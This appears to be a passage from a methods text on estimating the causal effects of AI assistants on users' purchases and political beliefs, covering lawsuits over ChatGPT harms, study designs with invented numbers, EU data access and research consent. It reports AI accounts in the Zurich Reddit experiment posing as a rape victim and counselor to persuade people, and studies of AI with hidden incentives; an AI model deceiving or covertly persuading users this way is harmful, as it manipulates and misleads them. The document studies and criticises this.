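All of these designs estimate averages, but some disputes are about individuals. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

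These allegations require different evidence. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety depends mainly on what the company knew and what it told people. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June, makes a similar claim about false assurances and seeks damages on behalf of the state's people. To establish that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, a court would need to know what that person would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

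We can't tell from an average effect whether an assistant caused a particular person's harm. Suppose an update reaches 100,000 randomly chosen users, and 30 of them harm themselves, compared with 20 among 100,000 users who keep the old version. The update caused a net 10 cases. If it prevented none, it caused 10 of the 30, so there is about a 33 percent chance that it caused any given case.

But the update may also have helped some people. If it prevented 10 of the 20 cases that would have occurred under the old version, it must have caused 20 of the 30 that did occur, or 67 percent. If it prevented all 20, it caused all 30. The data therefore fit any share from 33 to 100 percent.

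An average effect of zero wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had harmed nobody, because harms and benefits can cancel out. A harmful average doesn't prove any one person's claim either. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and a probability range that starts at 33 percent doesn't settle that.

Evidence about the individual can narrow the range. The conversation log may show whether the person had a plan before the chatbot mentioned one, or acted on a specific false statement. Researchers could also send the same messages to another version of the chatbot to see how it would have replied, but they still couldn't know how the person would have reacted to those replies.

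The comparison also depends on the allegation. If the allegation is that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, the baseline could be no conversation at all. If it is that ChatGPT failed to discourage one, the baseline has to be a chatbot that would have urged the person to get help. The two can give different answers about the same death, because someone who would have died without any conversation might have survived if the chatbot had urged them to get help.

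## Two study designs with numbers

A company or regulator can use an average effect to learn how many purchases or beliefs an assistant changes, but not to settle a dispute about one person. The two designs below estimate average effects, the first on purchases and the second on beliefs. The figures are invented unless the text names the study they come from.

### Purchases with and without the link

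Suppose a television series about baking leads many people to ask an assistant for bread recipes, and its answers include a link to a particular kitchen scale. Purchases of the scale are either referred, through the assistant's link, or direct, by people who search for the scale or go straight to a shop's website. Visits to the hat's page on Amazon were divided in the same way.

| | Usual day | Day of the surge | Change |
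|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that link to the scale | 10,000 | 50,000 | +40,000 |
| Referred purchases | 100 | 220 | +120 |
| Direct purchases | 400 | 405 | +5 |

The naive rate is 1 percent, the share of answers on a usual day that lead to a purchase through the link. Direct purchases barely changed during the surge, so the series doesn't seem to have made people want scales. The caused rate is therefore 120 / 40,000, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, a usual day's 10,000 answers cause at most 30 of the 100 referred purchases, so at least 70 would have happened anyway.

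Random variation in the number of purchases makes this estimate uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 120 extra purchases is about 90 to 150, which corresponds to a caused share of about 22 to 38 percent.

The rule for steady demand has to change too. Sharma and colleagues counted demand as steady if direct visits on Amazon varied by no more than 30 percent of the jump in traffic. Here, 30 percent of the jump is 12,000, so direct purchases could rise from 400 to more than 12,000 and still pass. Researchers should instead compare the change in direct purchases with the 120 extra referred purchases. A single surge is a poor test because 400 daily purchases typically vary by about 20 by chance. Averaging over 25 similar surges reduces that variation to about 4.

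### Advice that people follow later

The analogy with Amazon's links fails when people follow advice without clicking. Someone might read the recipe, remember the name of the scale, and search for it and buy it two days later. The assistant caused that purchase, but the purchase is counted in the direct part.

Suppose 80 people do this, so direct purchases linked to the surge rise from 400 to 480. The answers have now caused 200 purchases, a rate of 0.5 percent, but counting only referred purchases still gives 0.3 percent. The steadiness rule would discard this surge, because a rise caused by advice looks the same as a rise caused by the series. This worsens the underestimate, since researchers would be left mainly with surges in which few people followed the advice later.

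In the linear model used earlier for Amazon, direct purchases now depend on the assistant's answers as well as on u, the unobserved demand for the product:

direct purchases = d × (answers with the link) + γ₃u + noise

The covariance between answers and direct purchases becomes:

d × (variance of answers) + γ₁ × γ₃ × (variance of u)

The first term comes from delayed advice and the second from shared demand. The data show only their sum.

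The estimate can also be too high. Sharma and colleagues expect their method to work where the referred and direct routes take similar effort, because new demand then shows up in both. But a link beside a recipe may be much easier to use than a search. If the series itself made 60 viewers want a scale, and all of them bought it through the link, direct purchases would stay steady. The assistant would have caused only 60 of the 120 extra referred purchases, and the true rate would be 0.15 percent.

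Researchers could address the first problem by also separating buyers who use the assistant from those who don't. Suppose each group usually makes 200 of the 400 direct purchases. If non-users still buy 200 scales directly but users buy 280, the advice probably caused the extra 80. If both groups buy 40 percent more, the series is the more likely cause. This assumes that the series affects both groups equally, which may be wrong if keen bakers are more likely to ask for recipes.

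The company could avoid that assumption by leaving the scale out of the answers for a random half of users. Suppose 25,000 people get an answer that names the scale and buy 325 scales by any route, including purchases made days later, while 25,000 others get the recipe alone and buy 200. Naming the scale caused 125 more purchases, equal to 0.5 percent of the users who saw it named. Counting only referred purchases could understate a chatbot's effect if enough people follow its advice without using the link, even though counting clicks overstated the effect of Amazon's recommendations.

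### A changed model and repeated surveys

The second design measures beliefs. Suppose a company has a new model that speaks more favorably of rent control than the old one does. It could run the study as follows:

1. Before the launch, participants answer questions about rent control and several other topics.
2. The company randomly divides them into three groups, which move to the new model in weeks 1, 5 and 9.
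3. Everyone answers the questions again at the end of weeks 4 and 8, whether or not they still use the assistant.
4. Researchers compare people who have moved with people still on the old model.

Moving the groups on different dates helps separate the model's effect from the effect of news. A widely reported rent strike in week 3 would affect all three groups at once, whereas an effect of the model should begin in each group when that group moves.

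But the comparison group has to be people who are still on the old model. Suppose the first group shifts by 2 points by the end of week 4 and by another 2 points by the end of week 8. The second group moves to the new model in week 5 and also shifts by 2 points by the end of week 8. Comparing the two groups' changes over those last four weeks gives 2 − 2 = 0, as if the new model had no effect. Comparing the second group with the third, which is still on the old model, gives the right answer.

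Before the launch, researchers can check the first stage by comparing the two models' replies to past questions, as with the GPT-4o update. During the study, they count how many people had at least one conversation in which the assistant favored rent control. If the figure is 6 percent on the new model and 1 percent on the old, the first stage is 5 percentage points. If attitudes on the new model are also 0.018 standard deviations more favorable on average, the Wald ratio is:

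0.018 / 0.05 = 0.36 standard deviations

This is the complier effect, if the exclusion restriction holds.

Researchers can run a partial check using placebo topics, such as school uniforms, on which the two models gave the same answers before the launch. If attitudes to uniforms shift as much as attitudes to rent control, something other than slanted answers is probably at work. With 20 placebo topics, about one will appear to shift by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so researchers should look at the whole range of placebo results. Even if those results show no problem, something specific to rent control, such as press coverage of the new model's answers about it, could have shifted attitudes.

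### People who leave

Some people may dislike the new model, quit and ignore the final survey. Suppose 83 percent of the old-model group respond but only 81 percent of the new-model group do. Then about 2.4 percent of the old-model respondents (2 in every 83) would not have responded if they had been given the new model.

Nobody knows which respondents these are. Assuming attitudes follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the old-model group's average by about 0.06 standard deviations if they are the strongest supporters of rent control, or raise it by the same amount if they are the strongest opponents. Either error is more than three times the 0.018 that the study is designed to detect. If the response rates differed by only 0.2 points, the possible error would be less than 0.01.

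Researchers can achieve such a small gap. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments, response rates differed by only 0.1 points between groups. But Velez and colleagues paid people $10 for that survey, and most companies' users have no such reason to reply.

### How many people the study needs

For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

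people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The earlier advertising formula rounds 15.7 up to 16. Detecting the effect of the eight weeks of hidden arguments, 0.034 standard deviations, takes 15.7 / 0.034², or about 13,600 people per group.

Adjusting for participants' answers from before the study reduces the required sample size, as in the single-conversation experiments. If those answers have a correlation of r with the final answers, researchers can multiply the required sample size by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it from 13,600 to about 4,900.

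Adjusting for several earlier answers from each person gives a more precise estimate than adjusting for one. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's attitude to universal basic income, along with a few other traits. With 2,566 respondents, their estimate had a standard error of 0.018. It would have been about 0.04 without the adjustment, which removed roughly 80 percent of the variance. Even so, the study had only about a 47 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 with the usual two-sided test, or 60 percent with the one-sided test they had registered.

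The table gives the number of people needed per group.

| Average effect, in standard deviations | No earlier answers | One earlier answer (correlation 0.8) | Several earlier answers (80% less variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (everyone has an open conversation) | 121 | 44 | 24 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of hidden arguments) | 13,600 | 4,900 | 2,700 |
| 0.018 (5% exposed, effect on them 0.36) | 48,500 | 17,400 | 9,700 |
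| 0.0035 (5% exposed, effect on them 0.07) | 1.28 million | 461,000 | 256,000 |

Halving the share of people exposed quadruples the sample size needed. The last row uses the complier effect of the hidden arguments, and a study that large could only be run by a company with very many users.

Recruiting from outside would be hard even for the third row. At the enrollment rate in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, filling two groups of 48,500 would take about 109 million invitations.

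A study needs fewer participants if it includes only people who are likely to be exposed. Suppose past conversations identify a fifth of users who will account for four-fifths of the exposure. Then 20 percent of participants will be exposed instead of 5 percent, the average effect rises to 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072, and about 3,000 people per group are enough without any earlier answers. The result would describe only this fifth of users.

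Detecting an effect is also easier than estimating its size precisely. With 48,500 people per group and an estimate of 0.018, the confidence interval for the complier effect would still run from about 0.11 to 0.61.

### Who holds the data

No single source records everything that these designs need.

| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Conversations, model versions and clicks on links | Beliefs, and purchases on other websites |
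| Browser panels | Volunteers' conversations and browsing on the web | Use of phone apps, and often purchases |
| Donated chats | Past conversations that people export and share | Deleted chats, and what people did afterward |
| An assistant built by researchers | Conversations, random assignment and survey answers | How people use the assistants they already have |

A browser panel covering one in 1,000 of the assistant's users would record an average of only 0.12 of the 120 extra kitchen scale purchases, so researchers would need to combine data from a very large number of surges. The company and a retailer could measure the effect much better by matching their records, with their customers' permission.

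Researchers could use donated chats to see what people read about rent control, but people choose whether to donate and may leave out sensitive conversations. Donations would be more useful if researchers recruited people before the company randomly moved them to the new model.

ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, which brings OpenAI under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the article gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them. Article 40(12) is open to unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, but covers only data that is publicly accessible on the service. Most conversations are private, so the second route would be of little use here.

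Neither route was open at OpenAI by early December 2026, because the company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The systemic risks listed there include harm to elections, mental well-being and fundamental rights. A study of political beliefs easily fits that list, but researchers studying purchases would probably have to argue that bad recommendations threaten consumer protection, which the act treats as a fundamental right.

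It is not yet settled whether Article 40 covers ordinary chatbot conversations. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the act has no category for very large AI platforms, which is why the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and that its 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its EU users. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and the chat function might count as one.

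The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for records of which users got a new model and when. But access to data doesn't require the company to randomize those dates or to survey anyone about rent control.

The designation could help with the first design in another way. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists a public repository of advertisements among the new duties. OpenAI has announced that advertisers will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so researchers will need to separate purchases that follow an ad from those that follow the assistant's own advice.

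### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Both designs involve people's private conversations, and the second also changes what they read about politics. An experiment on Reddit shows what can happen when researchers don't ask participants first. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI to write replies in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

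The forum's users did not know they were in a study or that the replies came from AI. For some replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The team said that it had reviewed every comment for harm and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

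The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17 percent of standard AI replies and 18 percent of personalized ones earned a delta, compared with 3 percent of human replies. But these figures do not show how many people changed their minds because of the AI. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, with no comparison group that received none. Some posters who gave the AI a delta might have changed their minds anyway after reading a human's reply. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

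A random group of posts with no AI reply would have fixed the first problem. If 30 percent of posters awarded a delta to anyone when the AI replied, compared with 25 percent when it didn't, the AI changed the minds of a net 5 percent of posters.

The deception also makes the result hard to interpret, because posters may have responded to the AI's arguments or to its false personal claims. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience. The released data do not show which kind of AI reply each comment was.

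*Can AI Change Your View?* states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account differs. According to Swissinfo, the committee recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The university also said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Retraction Watch later reported that they had not followed the recommendations and that the lead researcher received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* explains that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The team decided not to publish its results.

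The claim that secrecy was necessary is only partly convincing. Telling posters which replies came from AI would have changed the treatment. But the team could have asked the moderators first, and one moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who did. A refusal would have been a reason to study other people instead.

Other researchers have hidden part of a study with participants' consent. Velez and colleagues told people that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on which topic. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to mislead received a correction before leaving. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the consent form told people that they would talk to an AI and that the form left out some details of the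 study. Afterward, the researchers revealed the AI's hidden incentive and asked participants whether it was morally wrong.

For the rent control study, the company could ask users to take part knowing that versions of the assistant may treat public issues differently. At the end, it would tell them which topic had changed, show them both models' answers and let them withdraw their data. The study is easier to defend if the company was going to release the new model anyway and randomizes only when each user gets it. Building a slanted model just for the study would expose people to influence they would not otherwise encounter.

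Asking for consent can shrink the effect a study measures, because people who expect persuasion may resist it. If a general warning reduced an effect of 0.034 standard deviations by a fifth, to 0.027, the study would need about 21,000 people per group instead of 13,600, before adjusting for earlier answers. The study would also measure the effect on people who had been warned, so the effect on ordinary users could be larger.
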